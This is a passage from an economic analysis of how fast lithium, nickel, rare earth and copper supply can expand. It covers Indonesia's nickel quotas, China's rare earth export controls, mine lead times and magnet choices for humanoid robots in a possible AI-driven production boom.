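| Goro, New Caledonia (nickel acid leaching) | decision to build, 2004 | 2010 | 6 years |

These times leave out exploration and most of the permitting, so they are much shorter than the average lead time from discovery to production. Mines also take time to reach full production after they start producing. Kathleen Valley officially opened in September 2024 and produced about 28,000 tonnes of concentrate that quarter. It produced 87,000 tonnes in the same quarter a year later, according to Argus' *Australia's Liontown lifts Li production in Jul-Sep* (2025).

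The industry's small size also made fast growth easier. Australia and Chile mined about 77% of the world's lithium in 2015, and all other countries together produced only 7,400 tonnes. By 2025 those other countries produced 142,000 tonnes, a 19-fold increase that required only a few dozen new operations.

### Nickel pig iron

Nickel had a price boom in the 2000s much like copper's. Chinese steelmakers needed it for stainless steel, and the average price rose from $6,800 a tonne in 2002 to $37,200 in 2007, with a brief peak above $50,000. Mine output rose by only about a quarter over those five years.

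The high price made an old, crude method of smelting nickel ore profitable. Most of the world's nickel is in laterites, soft tropical ores that lie near the surface but are hard to refine into pure metal. Chinese companies began importing laterite from Indonesia and the Philippines and smelting it in small blast furnaces, some of which would otherwise have closed. The product, nickel pig iron, is mostly iron with a few per cent of nickel, which is not a problem for stainless steel makers because they need both metals.

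Owners could switch to nickel within months because they already had the furnaces. Larger electric furnaces later replaced these and produced a richer alloy at lower cost. Nickel pig iron grew from almost nothing in 2005 to roughly a fifth of world nickel supply within about eight years.

| Period | Price multiple | Output multiple | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 2002–2007 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
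| 10 years, 2002–2012 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 years, 2020–2025 | 0.9 | 1.6 | negative |

Nickel supply was about as unresponsive as copper supply over the first five years, but over ten years its implied elasticity was 0.7, compared with 0.15 for copper. Both metals went through the same China-led boom and faced the same rising fuel and steel costs. The main difference was that nickel producers found a way to use an abundant ore they had largely ignored.

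### Indonesia's expansion

Indonesia has about 44% of the world's nickel reserves, according to SOAS's *Indonesia's Nickel Boom* (2026). For years the country exported raw ore, and Chinese smelters earned most of the profit. The government banned ore exports in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and imposed it again in January 2020, two years earlier than planned. Under the ban, companies that wanted the ore had to smelt it in Indonesia.

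The steelmaker Tsingshan and other Chinese companies built smelters in Indonesian industrial parks, each with its own port and coal power plants. They built the same furnace design dozens of times, often with the same crews, so each new line was cheaper and less risky than the last. Mining Technology's *Capacity additions to lift Indonesia's nickel supply in 2026* (2026) calls Chinese-led investment the main catalyst of the boom.

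Pig iron smelters need the richer layer of a laterite deposit, but Chinese companies also learned to process the poorer layer by high-pressure acid leaching, which dissolves the ore in hot sulphuric acid inside a pressure vessel and produces nickel suitable for batteries. Western companies had tried this for decades, with long delays and large cost overruns at plants such as Goro. The plants that Chinese companies built in Indonesia worked within months of starting, probably because the builders had learned from earlier failures and then copied a design that worked.

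Indonesian nickel output rose from about 770,000 tonnes in 2020 to 2.6 million in 2025. Output in the rest of the world fell by about a quarter, to 1.3 million, because mines elsewhere couldn't compete. Australian output fell by 54% in 2025 alone, according to *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026). World supply has exceeded demand every year since 2022, with a surplus of 182,000 tonnes in 2024 and 189,000 in the first nine months of 2025.

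World nickel output grew by 55% between 2020 and 2025 even though the real price fell by about 12%. A supply elasticity can't describe this growth because cheaper methods and Indonesian policy shifted the whole supply curve, letting producers profitably sell far more nickel at any given price.

### Indonesia's quotas

Indonesia caused a nickel glut and is now trying to end it by cutting mining quotas. Every miner needs a quota, and the government approved 379 million tonnes of ore for 2025. It planned to allow only 260 to 270 million in 2026, according to Mining Weekly's *Indonesian nickel miner group says 2026 production quota additions to be granted* (2026). Eastmoney's *印尼政府已批准修订后的2026年RKAB镍矿生产配额约为2.9亿吨* (2026) reports that the ministry later raised the figure to about 290 million. The miners' association gives a total of 372 million.

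Actual output is a better guide than either figure. In Eastmoney's *APNI：2026年印尼镍矿获批配额高达3.72亿湿吨 2027年RKAB或进一步收紧* (2026), the association's secretary general puts output at about 320 million tonnes in 2025 and at most 230 million in the first ten months of 2026. At that pace, output for all of 2026 would be about 14% lower than in 2025. Indonesian smelters covered roughly half of the difference by importing 22 to 25 million tonnes of ore, much of it from the Philippines.

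The cut has had little effect on the price. Nickel cost $16,570 a tonne on 1 September 2026, according to Crux Investor's *Indonesia's Quotas Might Backfire*, only 10% above the 2025 average. Home (2026), in *Indonesia's nickel curbs struggle to convince markets*, argues that controlling prices is much harder than dominating the market was. The government nevertheless plans to reduce the quota to between 225 and 250 million tonnes in 2027, according to Shangbao Indonesia's *印尼拟将2027年镍矿石产量配额 降至2.25亿—2.5亿吨* (2026).

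For 2027, 416 companies have applied to mine 750 million tonnes, more than twice what they mined in 2025. Some surely asked for more than they could mine because they expected the government to cut their requests. Still, the applications suggest that permits limit Indonesian output more than ore does, and that the government could quickly allow a large increase if demand soared. The government could also restrict supply. In June 2026, a state company began handling all exports of ferronickel and other iron alloys, which gives the government control over a third of the world's primary nickel, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *A third of global nickel supply to be under Indonesian state*.

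Frequent policy changes also discourage investors. Caixin Global's *How Indonesia Cornered the Nickel Market and Itself* (2026) lists two abandoned projects: an $8.45 billion battery plant planned by LG Energy Solution and a $2.6 billion refinery planned by BASF and Eramet. Low nickel prices contributed to the decision to abandon the refinery.

### Batteries without nickel

Buyers also responded to the nickel boom by shifting to lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no nickel or cobalt. These batteries store less energy per kilogram than nickel-based ones, so carmakers once considered them unsuitable for most cars, but they are cheaper and last longer. Energize's *Global battery demand surpasses 1 TWh for first time* reports that their share of the electric car market tripled in five years to nearly half. The IEA found that they now power well over half of the electric cars sold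 in emerging economies, twice the share in 2023.

If nickel-based batteries had kept their old share, about 400 million kWh of the electric vehicle batteries installed in 2025 would have used nickel instead of iron phosphate. At about 0.65 kg of nickel per kWh, they would have needed 260,000 tonnes, which is 7% of world mine output and about as much as the entire nickel surplus in 2025. The glut was therefore due to lower demand from battery makers as well as to Indonesian supply.

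The nickel price was only one reason carmakers moved toward iron phosphate cells. Engineers also found ways to pack the cells more tightly, and key patents expired in 2022. Still, carmakers changed a major part of their product in only a few years, less time than most new mines take to open.

Carmakers could not avoid lithium by switching to iron phosphate batteries, which need about as much of it as nickel-based ones. Sodium batteries can replace both types, but they were only beginning to reach the market during the 2022 boom. Carmakers also had little reason to buy less lithium, since a tripling of all battery material prices would make an electric car only about 5% more expensive, according to the IEA. This helps explain why the lithium price rose sevenfold while the nickel price rose by about two-thirds.

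### Environmental and local costs

The fast growth of Indonesia's nickel industry did a lot of damage. Its smelters run mainly on coal, so producing a tonne of nickel as pig iron emits several times as much carbon as producing a tonne from a typical sulphide mine. Miners have cleared rainforest to reach the shallow ore, and soil washing off the pits has harmed fisheries. Acid leaching leaves roughly 100 tonnes of waste for each tonne of nickel, and the region's heavy rain and earthquakes make that waste difficult to store safely. An explosion at a Morowali smelter in December 2023 killed 21 workers.

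Lithium brine producers evaporate huge amounts of water in some of the driest places on earth, and Indigenous communities in Chile and Argentina have protested that this threatens their wells and wetlands. In China's Jiangxi province, processing lepidolite, a low-grade lithium ore, has polluted rivers and left large amounts of waste.

Weak enforcement made some of the growth possible, and governments have begun to tighten it. Indonesia suspended 190 mining permits in September 2025, according to S&P Global, and now requires companies to set aside money to restore the land. Problems with permits and environmental approvals held back several Jiangxi lithium mines in 2026. A government that wanted an industrial explosion might accept environmental damage for speed, but people living near the mines may not accept it.

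### Would copper follow the same path?

Optimists can point out that when demand rose, companies built mines and smelters in one or two years, and supply overshot. Lim (2025), in *Indonesia's nickel strategy proved to be a 'great success'*, describes how quickly Indonesia built its industry, though he also warns of overcapacity. The world did not run short of ore either. Lithium reserves grew by about 75% between 2020 and 2025, according to IEA's *Will there be enough critical minerals for growing EV adoption* (2026). They increased by about 16 million tonnes, while miners extracted only about 1 million.

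Sceptics reply that both cases were unusual. The Jakarta Post's *Beyond the nickel boom* (2026) argues that Indonesia's success owed much to luck. The country had an enormous deposit of shallow ore and cheap coal, and it banned exports just as Chinese companies had a proven smelter design and money to invest. About 83% of Indonesia's nickel went into stainless steel rather than batteries in 2025, according to Fulcrum's *Prabowo's Nickel State*, so the boom depended on China's large existing stainless steel industry.

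Recent increases in lithium and nickel supply are small in tonnage compared with those in copper. Lithium miners added 68,000 tonnes in 2025, and Indonesian nickel miners added an average of about 370,000 tonnes a year from 2020 to 2025. Copper mines added more than twice as much as the nickel miners each year from 2012 to 2016, although the copper industry is usually considered slow. Doubling copper use in machinery, power systems and data centres would require an extra 14 million tonnes a year. To supply that, miners would have to dig 2.8 billion more tonnes of ore annually, almost nine times what Indonesian nickel miners dug in 2025.

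Size alone does not determine how fast an industry can grow, because a larger industry also has more engineers, suppliers and money to expand with. Mined copper was worth about $220 billion in 2025, about 0.2% of world GDP, so the world could afford to build many more copper mines. The more serious obstacle is that copper has no obvious equivalent of nickel laterite, a rich, shallow ore that a new method could suddenly make useful. Copper miners mostly face deeper deposits and lower grades.

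The closest parallel in copper is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where Chinese companies also invested heavily and some of the ore is several times richer than the world average. Its copper output roughly tripled between 2015 and 2024. But world output grew by only about a fifth, because Congo had started with just 5% of the total and many older mines elsewhere were declining.

Rapid expansion also relied on cheap inputs from the rest of the economy. Acid leaching needs large amounts of sulphur, and half of the seaborne sulphur trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz. When conflict closed the strait in 2026, acid became the largest cost at some mineral processing plants, ahead of energy, according to the IEA. The same report finds that building a refinery costs 20% to over 150% more outside the country that dominates the industry, which suggests that other countries could not easily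 copy China's speed.

The construction times are the part of this record most likely to apply to an AI-driven boom. Human crews can build a mine or smelter in one to two years when the deposit is known, the design is standard and the government cooperates, and robots might do it faster. The elasticities are a poorer guide to copper, because the lithium industry was tiny and nickel producers changed their method.

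Making 205 million humanoid robots a year would take 21% of current lithium output, less than miners added in 2025 alone. Making 2.1 billion a year would require total output to rise to about 3.2 times its current level. Lithium miners achieved a slightly larger increase between 2020 and 2025, but they would now have to repeat it from a base more than three times as large. At the same pace, that would take about five years, whereas robot production that doubled every year would grow from 205 million to 2.1 billion in a little over three.

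## Rare earths: refining, by-products and export controls

On 17 November 2026, a kilogram of dysprosium oxide cost $4,875 in Europe and about $220 in China, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Supply elasticity relates output to price, but dysprosium has no single price. Indonesia restricts nickel with mining quotas, while China's control over rare earths extends from the mine to the finished magnet. Miners can't produce more dysprosium without digging up a much larger amount of other rare earths.

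### One ore, many metals

The world market for rare earths was about 194,000 tonnes in 2024, according to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*. Nearly half of that was cerium and lanthanum, which go into catalysts and glass polish and are worth very little. The four magnet metals accounted for 96% of the market's $6.4 billion value. About 2,700 tonnes was dysprosium. Its supply is subject to what economists call the balance problem, because at this average mix each extra tonne comes with 32 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium and nearly 40 tonnes of other rare earths.

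A mine owner responds to the value of everything in the ore, so the effect of a higher dysprosium price depends on dysprosium's share of that value:

output multiple = (1 − share + share × dysprosium price multiple)^(elasticity of supply for the whole mix)

At Chinese prices, dysprosium provides roughly 11% of the mine's revenue. If the supply elasticity for the whole mix is 0.5, doubling the dysprosium price raises output by only 5%. Raising the price 22-fold, to the European level, raises output by about 80%. At that price dysprosium would bring in most of the mine's revenue, and NdPr would be the by-product. The true response would be smaller, because the extra NdPr would lower the NdPr price.

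The mix also varies by deposit. Hard-rock mines such as Mountain Pass in California and Mount Weld in Australia produce mostly light rare earths. Most dysprosium and terbium come from clays in southern China and Myanmar, where miners wash the metals out with a chemical solution. Expanding Mountain Pass therefore adds a lot of NdPr but hardly any dysprosium.

Binder's answer to the balance problem is to mine as much ore as needed and stockpile or discard the surplus. This would add little to the cost of a robot. Producing a robot's 57 g of dysprosium equivalent yields about 2.4 kg of rare earths at the average mix, which includes all the NdPr the robot needs and is worth about $80 at 2024 prices. However, mines and refineries would have to be bigger and would leave more waste, some of it radioactive.

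### Quotas and refineries

China has set mining quotas for rare earths since 2006. Officials enforce them with satellite photographs, video surveillance and invoice checks. Since February 2024, one state company has held the entire quota for the clays. Between 2018 and 2024, the government raised the total quota from 120,000 to 270,000 tonnes but left the clay quota at about 19,000. Refiners imported the additional heavy rare earths they needed from Myanmar, which mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, mostly in informal mines.

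An elasticity calculated from Chinese output would therefore mostly measure the government's decisions. China has also shown that light rare earth mining can more than double in six years when the government allows it.

Refining is harder than mining because the rare earths are chemically almost identical. Refiners dissolve the mixture in acid and stir it with an organic solvent that picks up some elements slightly more readily than others. They repeat the solvent step hundreds of times. Separating the heavy elements can take up to 40 times as many stages as separating the light ones, according to the IEA. Other plants then turn the separated oxides into metal, alloy and magnets.

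The table shows that China's dominance grows along this chain. The figures cover only the four magnet metals, and the last two columns also exclude Myanmar.

| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 | Share of demand outside China that local producers can meet | Planned output outside China, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | 45% | over 50,000 t |
| Refining | 91% | 20% | under 40,000 t |
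| Magnets | 94% | 14% | 18,000 t |

A robot contains about 1 kg of these metals, so the magnet plants planned for 2035 could supply about 18 million robots a year if all their magnets went to robots.

### The price spike of 2010 and 2011

China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths in 2010. In July, it cut that year's export quota by 40%, from about 50,000 tonnes to 30,000. In September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese patrol boats near disputed islands, shipments to Japan largely stopped for about two months.

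The table gives approximate yearly average prices outside China, per kilogram of oxide.

| Oxide | 2009 | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | $4 | $100 | $2 |
| Neodymium | $20 | $230 | $40 |
| Dysprosium | $115 | $1,450 | $200 |

Cerium is the most plentiful rare earth, yet its price rose the most in percentage terms. The quota limited the total weight of exports, so a kilogram of cerium used as much of the quota as a kilogram of dysprosium. Exporters preferred to ship the more valuable metals, so cerium became scarce abroad while it stayed cheap in China.

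Official world mine output of rare earths fell by about 15% between 2010 and 2012, even though most prices had risen at least tenfold. The episode shows how long companies outside China took to replace lost supply, but it was a supply shock, so it isn't evidence of how much miners would produce if demand rose.

The American company Molycorp owned the Mountain Pass mine, where mining had stopped in 2002. Molycorp raised money on the stock market in 2010, spent more than $1.5 billion on the mine and a new refinery, and restarted production in 2012. The Australian company Lynas borrowed $250 million from Japanese backers in 2011 and opened a refinery in Malaysia in late 2012, after protests over its radioactive waste. In 2014, the two companies' mines produced about 13,000 tonnes, a tenth of world output. By then the neodymium price had fallen by almost three-quarters from its 2011 average.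 Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, while Lynas survived because its lenders eased their terms.

Smugglers and industrial buyers reacted much sooner. Unlicensed miners in southern China sold to smugglers, and in 2011 customs offices abroad recorded far more rare earths arriving from China than Chinese customs recorded leaving. Glass polishers began reusing cerium, oil refiners switched to catalysts with less lanthanum, and magnet makers used less dysprosium. Buyers cut back so much that exporters used only a little over half of the 2011 quota. China abolished the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

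Some of the savings lasted. The IEA credits Japanese policy after 2010 with cutting the country's rare earth demand by 30%. Part of that drop probably came from magnet factories moving abroad, since Japan's share of world production of sintered magnets, the strongest type, fell from nearly half in 2005 to about 5% in 2024.

### Export controls since 2025

On 4 April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers abroad cut production or temporarily closed assembly lines. China granted more licences over the following months, and magnet shipments recovered.

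In October, China announced that it would require export licences for five more elements and for foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese processing technology. The five included holmium, which magnet makers had started using in place of dysprosium after April. China suspended the October rules in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, but the April rules still apply.

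In 2026, China also targeted particular buyers. It tightened controls on exports to Japan in January. Japan's imports of dysprosium materials fell by 82% in the first half of the year, to 13 tonnes, according to Japanese customs data reported by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%*, 2026). In June, China imposed controls on ten American organisations, including the rare earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth (Shanghai Metals Market, *China Hits Back*). In July, it barred exports of goods with possible military uses to 14 European organisations (Shanghai Metals Market, *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains*, 2026).

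The tonnages involved are tiny. From June 2024 to March 2025, China sent the United States an average of 76.8 tonnes a month of the compounds and metals it now controls. From November 2025 to September 2026, the average was 19.3 tonnes. The resulting price gaps on 17 November 2026 were enormous:

| Oxide | Price per kg in China | Price per kg abroad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium | $9 | $1,650 (North America) | 185 |
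| Dysprosium | $220 | $4,875 (Europe) | 22 |
| Terbium | $944 | $10,500 (Europe) | 11 |

China does not restrict exports of NdPr, and the price of NdPr has risen far less. MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, expected to sell NdPr oxide for about $100 a kilogram in late 2026, according to *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). The price in mid-2025 was about $60.

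Rare earth prices can be quoted per kilogram or per tonne, so it helps to check the units. Misreading $100,000 a tonne as a price per kilogram would make one robot seem to contain more than $100,000 worth of NdPr. Mistaking an oxide price for a metal price causes a smaller error. Most prices are for oxide, and a kilogram of oxide yields only about 0.86 kg of metal.

Even at the European price, a robot's dysprosium would cost only about $320, or 1% of a $30,000 robot. A robot maker could afford that, but a company that China refuses to supply may not find enough dysprosium at any price. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, about a thousand times the value of the rare earth market. This estimate is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because it assumes China grants no licences and counts the full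 sales value of every affected car, phone and aircraft. Manufacturers would have time to redesign some products, as they did after 2010.

The controls matter much less for forecasts of world robot production than for forecasts of American or European production. Chinese robot makers can buy dysprosium at the Chinese price, and their government could raise the quotas to supply them.

### Price floors and new plants

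Western governments are trying to avoid a repeat of Molycorp's collapse. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense agreed to buy $400 million of MP Materials' shares and guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for NdPr for ten years. The guaranteed price was nearly twice the market price at the time, and the government pays the difference when the market price is lower.

The guarantee has cost little so far. MP Materials received $8.1 million under it in the third quarter of 2026, or about $8 for each kilogram it sold. At current output, that is roughly $32 million a year. If the market price fell back to $60 a kilogram, the cost would rise to about $200 million a year, which is still small for a defence department. Lynas has negotiated minimum prices with its customers for more than half of its output.

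MP Materials produced 1,018 tonnes of NdPr in the third quarter of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier. The company was already increasing production at its refinery before the price floor took effect on 1 October 2025, and output had grown by 51% in the preceding year (MP Materials, 2025). The recent growth is therefore weak evidence that the price floor raised output. The floor is more likely to affect plants that have yet to open.

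The table shows how long some recent projects outside China have taken.

| Project | Start | First output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas, heavy rare earth separation, Malaysia | announcement, mid-2024 | May 2025 | about 1 year |
| MP Materials, heavy rare earth separation, California | government deal, July 2025 | due late 2026 | about 1.5 years |
| Neo Performance Materials, magnets, Estonia | construction, mid-2023 | September 2025 | about 2 years |
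| MP Materials, first magnet plant, Texas | construction, April 2022 | first sales due late 2026 | over 4 years |
| MP Materials, second magnet plant, Texas | government deal, July 2025 | due late 2028 | over 3 years |

The quickest projects added equipment to working refineries. The last steps before commercial production can be slow. In November 2025, MP Materials expected to start commercial production at its first Texas plant by the end of the year, according to Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). A year later, it had just completed the tests its customers require and was preparing its first shipments to General Motors. The company's chief operating officer also warned that minor disruptions at separation plants can have effects lasting several weeks.

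Money is a smaller obstacle than time. The IEA puts the capital cost of new rare earth capacity at around $100,000 per yearly tonne for mining and $200,000 for refining. If NdPr makes up a quarter of a mine's output, the mines and refineries for 10 million robots a year would cost about $11 billion. That is less than 4% of one year's sales of those robots at $30,000 each, so robot makers could pay for the plants themselves.

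Other investors are less keen. Shares in a fund of rare earth companies outside China fell by 30% between the end of September and late November 2026, despite the high prices. Analysts at Sprott, which runs the fund, blame much of the fall on investors who had bought with borrowed money. But lenders also can't judge much from today's price about what a refinery will earn when it opens in several years, especially if China could end the shortage by issuing more licences. James Litinsky, who runs MP Materials, told investors in 2025 that most of the projects then being promoted would not work "at virtually any price". Litinsky has an interest in discouraging competitors, though Molycorp's bankruptcy supports the warning.

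New mines don't help much if only China can refine their ore. Steenkampskraal, a South African mine whose first sales are expected in early 2027, already has Chinese buyers for its concentrate. Building refineries elsewhere requires specialised equipment that few companies outside China make, and delivery can take several years. It also requires practical knowledge that Chinese engineers have built up over decades. Capable AI might reconstruct some of that knowledge quickly, but companies would still have to build the equipment and run the separation stages until they worked reliably.

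### Which metal would run out first

Alden argues that a robot boom would shift demand from the heavy rare earths that China dominates towards NdPr, which Western companies already refine. This holds relative to electric cars, whose magnets run hotter, but not relative to current supply, because robots need about 16 kg of NdPr for each kilogram of dysprosium equivalent and the world market supplies 18.5 kg. If robots took a growing share of both, the heavy metals would run out slightly sooner than NdPr.

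Outside China, the difference is larger. Companies there refine about 7,800 tonnes of NdPr a year, enough for 8.7 million robots, by Alden's count. They mine about 16,000 tonnes, so new refineries could double the supply without new mines. They mine and refine little of the heavy metals. MP Materials aims to produce 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year. If all of it were dysprosium, that would be enough for 3.5 million robots, and a typical share of terbium would raise that to nearly 5 million. The company intends much of this output for car magnets.

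New heavy rare earth mines would help with both shortages, because their ore also contains NdPr. Serra Verde in Brazil, the only significant source of heavy rare earths outside Asia, aims to produce 6,400 tonnes of rare earth oxides a year by the end of 2027.

Dysprosium is therefore likely to run short first, but a shortage of NdPr could last longer. Designers can save dysprosium by keeping a motor cooler, which lets them use a lower grade of magnet. Moving down one grade cuts the heavy rare earths by up to half. NdPr makes up more than a quarter of the weight of nearly all NdFeB magnets of any grade, so saving it requires using fewer magnets or a different kind.

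### Motors with fewer rare earths

Magnet makers already save dysprosium through grain-boundary diffusion. They coat a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heat it, so the metal seeps inwards along the boundaries between the crystal grains. It penetrates only a few millimetres, which suits the thin magnets in robot joints. Alden's estimate of the dysprosium in a robot already includes this saving, so a forecaster can't subtract it again. The method doesn't save any NdPr, and the IEA lists the equipment for it among the bottlenecks outside China.

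Ferrite magnets, the cheap kind used in loudspeakers and on fridges, are mostly iron oxide and contain no rare earths. Estimates of how well they would work in robots seem to conflict. Binder notes that ferrite has only about a tenth of the energy product of NdFeB, while Alden expects ferrite motors to be only about 30% heavier for the same torque.

The two figures measure different things. The energy product is the most magnetic energy that a given volume of magnet can supply to the gap between the moving and fixed parts of a motor. For magnets of the same shape, the strength of the field varies with the square root of the energy product, so ferrite gives about a third of the field. A designer who wanted to restore the full field with magnets alone would need about ten times the volume. Ferrite is about two-thirds as dense, so the magnets would weigh about 6.5 times as much. But magnets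 are only a small part of a motor, which consists mostly of steel and copper:

increase in motor weight = magnets' share of motor weight × (6.5 − 1)

The motor becomes 30% heavier if magnets make up 5.5% of it, which matches Alden's figure, and 55% heavier if they make up 10%. The formula leaves out the extra steel for a larger rotor, which would add weight. It also leaves out designs that would reduce weight, such as arranging the magnets to concentrate their field or shaping the rotor so that its steel produces some of the torque.

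So Binder and Alden can both be right, but a 30% weight increase is an optimistic estimate for motors with a lot of magnet material, such as those in many Chinese humanoids. Strong currents can also partly demagnetise ferrite, which limits the short bursts of force a robot needs to catch itself or lift a load. If a 60 kg robot had 12 kg of motors, making them 30% heavier would add 3.6 kg, and the joints would need to be a little stronger to carry it. That would be acceptable in a warehouse robot. The small hand joints have no room for bulkier motors, but they account for only a modest share of the magnets.

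Magnet-free motors create their field with electric current. A robot that stands still or holds a box must keep its joints in position, and a magnet-free motor needs extra current to do this, which drains the battery and heats the joint. Car motors rarely have to hold a position, and about a third of battery-electric cars already run without NdFeB motors. If carmakers stopped using NdFeB magnets in their motors altogether, they would free enough dysprosium and terbium for about 26 million robots a year, but only enough NdPr for about 8 million.

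Higher gear ratios reduce the need for magnets of any kind, from as much as 4.5 kg per robot to about 2 kg. But they also add friction and make the joints stiffer, so the legs absorb the shock of each step badly. Robot makers would also have to buy more precision reducers, which are expensive.

These savings can be combined. If designers used high gear ratios throughout and ferrite for 70% of the remaining magnets, the NdPr in a robot would fall from 0.92 kg to about 0.17 kg. Current world supply would then be enough for about 510 million robots a year instead of 95 million. If robot production doubled annually, that would postpone the shortage by about two and a half years. At 2.1 billion robots a year, robot makers would still need about four times the current supply of NdPr, compared with 22 times with today's designs.

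## How long a new mine takes

On average, a new mine opens about 16 years after its deposit is discovered. But this average is a poor guide to how soon a price shock would increase metal supply, because companies already know of many deposits they could mine, and much of the 16 years is spent waiting.

### What the averages measure

Most published lead times come from a single database. In 2023, S&P Global examined 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023 on deposits found since 1980. Their lead times averaged 15.7 years and ranged from 6 to 32. S&P Global later put the average at 17.9 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2023. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) reports that including mines opened in 2024 lowers this average to 17.8. The latest edition, *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), gives averages of 14 years for 203 working mines, nearly 30 for 29 projects that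 have not opened, and 16 for the two groups combined.

More than half of the 127 mines produce gold, which an industrial explosion would hardly need. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) breaks down development times by metal and by stage. The table also includes a larger copper sample from S&P Global and an estimate from the IEA's *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2022). All figures are averages, in years.

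| Sample | Exploration and studies | Decision to build | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 gold mines | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| 34 copper mines | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| 13 nickel mines | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| 214 copper mines, some not yet open | 12.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 17.1 |
| IEA, 35 large mines opened 2010–2019 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 16.9 |

The IEA estimates that a new mine takes 16.5 years in total, with more than 12 for exploration and studies and 4 to 5 for construction. The construction period includes nearly two years of planning before building starts. The IEA based its estimate largely on S&P's data, so its agreement with S&P's figures is not independent confirmation.

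Much of the large apparent growth in lead times, from about 6 years for mines that opened in the 1990s, comes from the way S&P selects mines. The 2026 edition includes only deposits found since 1990, so any mine in it that opened in 1999 took nine years at most. Even if lead times had always been spread evenly between 5 and 35 years, this rule would make the average rise from 7 years for mines that opened in 1999 to 18.5 for those that opened in 2022.

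The more recent trend is harder to dismiss. Lead times averaged 12.7 years for mines that opened between 2005 and 2009, and if the sample includes deposits discovered since 1980, as in the 2023 edition, it could have captured lead times of at least 25 years for those mines. Crux Investor quotes S&P averages of 16.4 years for 2010–2014 and 17.5 years for 2015–2019, so most of the increase to 17.9 years had happened by 2010–2014.

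A sample of mines that opened also leaves out the projects that are stuck. Bonakdarpour and colleagues added these, assuming a 2030 opening where the owner gave no date, and the averages rose sharply:

| | Opened mines only (127) | With unopened projects (268) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 16 years | 24 years |
| Gold | 15 years | 21 years |
| Australia | 15 years | 20 years |
| Canada | 16 years | 27 years |
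| United States | 13 years | 29 years |

The first US figure is based on only three mines. The National Mining Association, an American trade group that argues for faster permits, helped pay for the study that produced the second figure, which supports its case. Manalo, using another sample, puts the US average at 19 years. Anyone citing a lead time for American mines can therefore choose between 13, 19 and 29 years, all from S&P.

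Geology explains only part of the differences between countries. According to Mining Weekly's *US mine development timeline second-longest in world, S&P Global says*, the larger sample gives about 34 years for Zambia but only 10 to 15 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although the two countries share the same belt of copper ore. But some national averages are based on as few as two mines.

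### Why new metal could come sooner

Lead times include every year since discovery, even years when nobody was working on the deposit. The Lithium Nevada deposit, found in 1978, had not become a mine 46 years later, but for most of that time the world needed very little lithium. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, 12 of them after its owners had finished the feasibility studies, which assess whether a mine would be profitable. The owners had trouble raising money, and the project changed hands several times. A high enough nickel price would probably have ended that wait much earlier.

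When demand jumps, companies already have projects at every stage of development, and those closest to completion open first. The table gives approximate times from the decision to go ahead with a project to its first extra metal, except in the last two rows, where the times are measured from an earlier point.

| Route | Time | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restart an idle mine | months to 2 years | Bald Hill, Australia (lithium); Mountain Pass, California (rare earths) |
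| Expand a working mine | 2 to 7 years | Lumwana, Zambia (copper), 2025 to 2028 if on schedule; underground mine at Oyu Tolgoi, Mongolia (copper), 2016 to 2023 |
| Build a mine that has its permits | 1 to 6 years | Quellaveco, Peru (copper), 2018 to 2022 |
| Permit and build a mine after the feasibility study | 3 to 15 years or more | Eagle, Michigan (nickel and copper), about 2006 to 2014 |
| Find a new deposit and mine it | 5 to 32 years or more | Kakula, Congo (copper), 2016 to 2021; Bystrinskoye, Russia (copper), 1986 to 2018 |

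Some ways of adding supply are even faster. The IEA notes that small-scale miners who dig cobalt by hand in Congo can raise or cut production quickly when the price changes. S&P also left out some satellite mines, which share a plant with an older mine nearby and so need less construction.

Expansions used to be cheap as well as quick, but their cost advantage has mostly gone. Adding a tonne of yearly copper capacity at an existing mine costs 65% more than it did in 2020, which is now close to the cost at a new mine, according to the IEA's *Copper prices have hit record highs, but smelters face mounting strategic pressures* (2026).

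The times in the table fit the China-led copper boom, when most of the new supply arrived six to ten years after prices soared. This was much less than 16 years because companies were mostly developing deposits they already knew about.

### What AI and robots could shorten

AI could help geologists choose where to drill by combining old maps, magnetic surveys, satellite images and drilling records. The International Energy Forum's *A Critical Minerals Enabled Energy Future* credits AI with dramatic improvements in discovery. S&P Global writes that AI significantly reduces exploration time and cost, but gives no figures.

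The best-known case of AI-guided exploration, the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia, is weaker evidence than it first appears because geologists had found ore there long before KoBold Metals bought a stake in 2022. KoBold, a Californian company that uses machine learning to choose drilling targets, used its software to help map the deposit and announced in 2024 that it was exceptionally large and rich. The company hoped to start production in the early 2030s, roughly ten years after its investment. A better test would compare how many AI-chosen and geologist-chosen targets become mines, but few of the AI-chosen ones have had time to do so.

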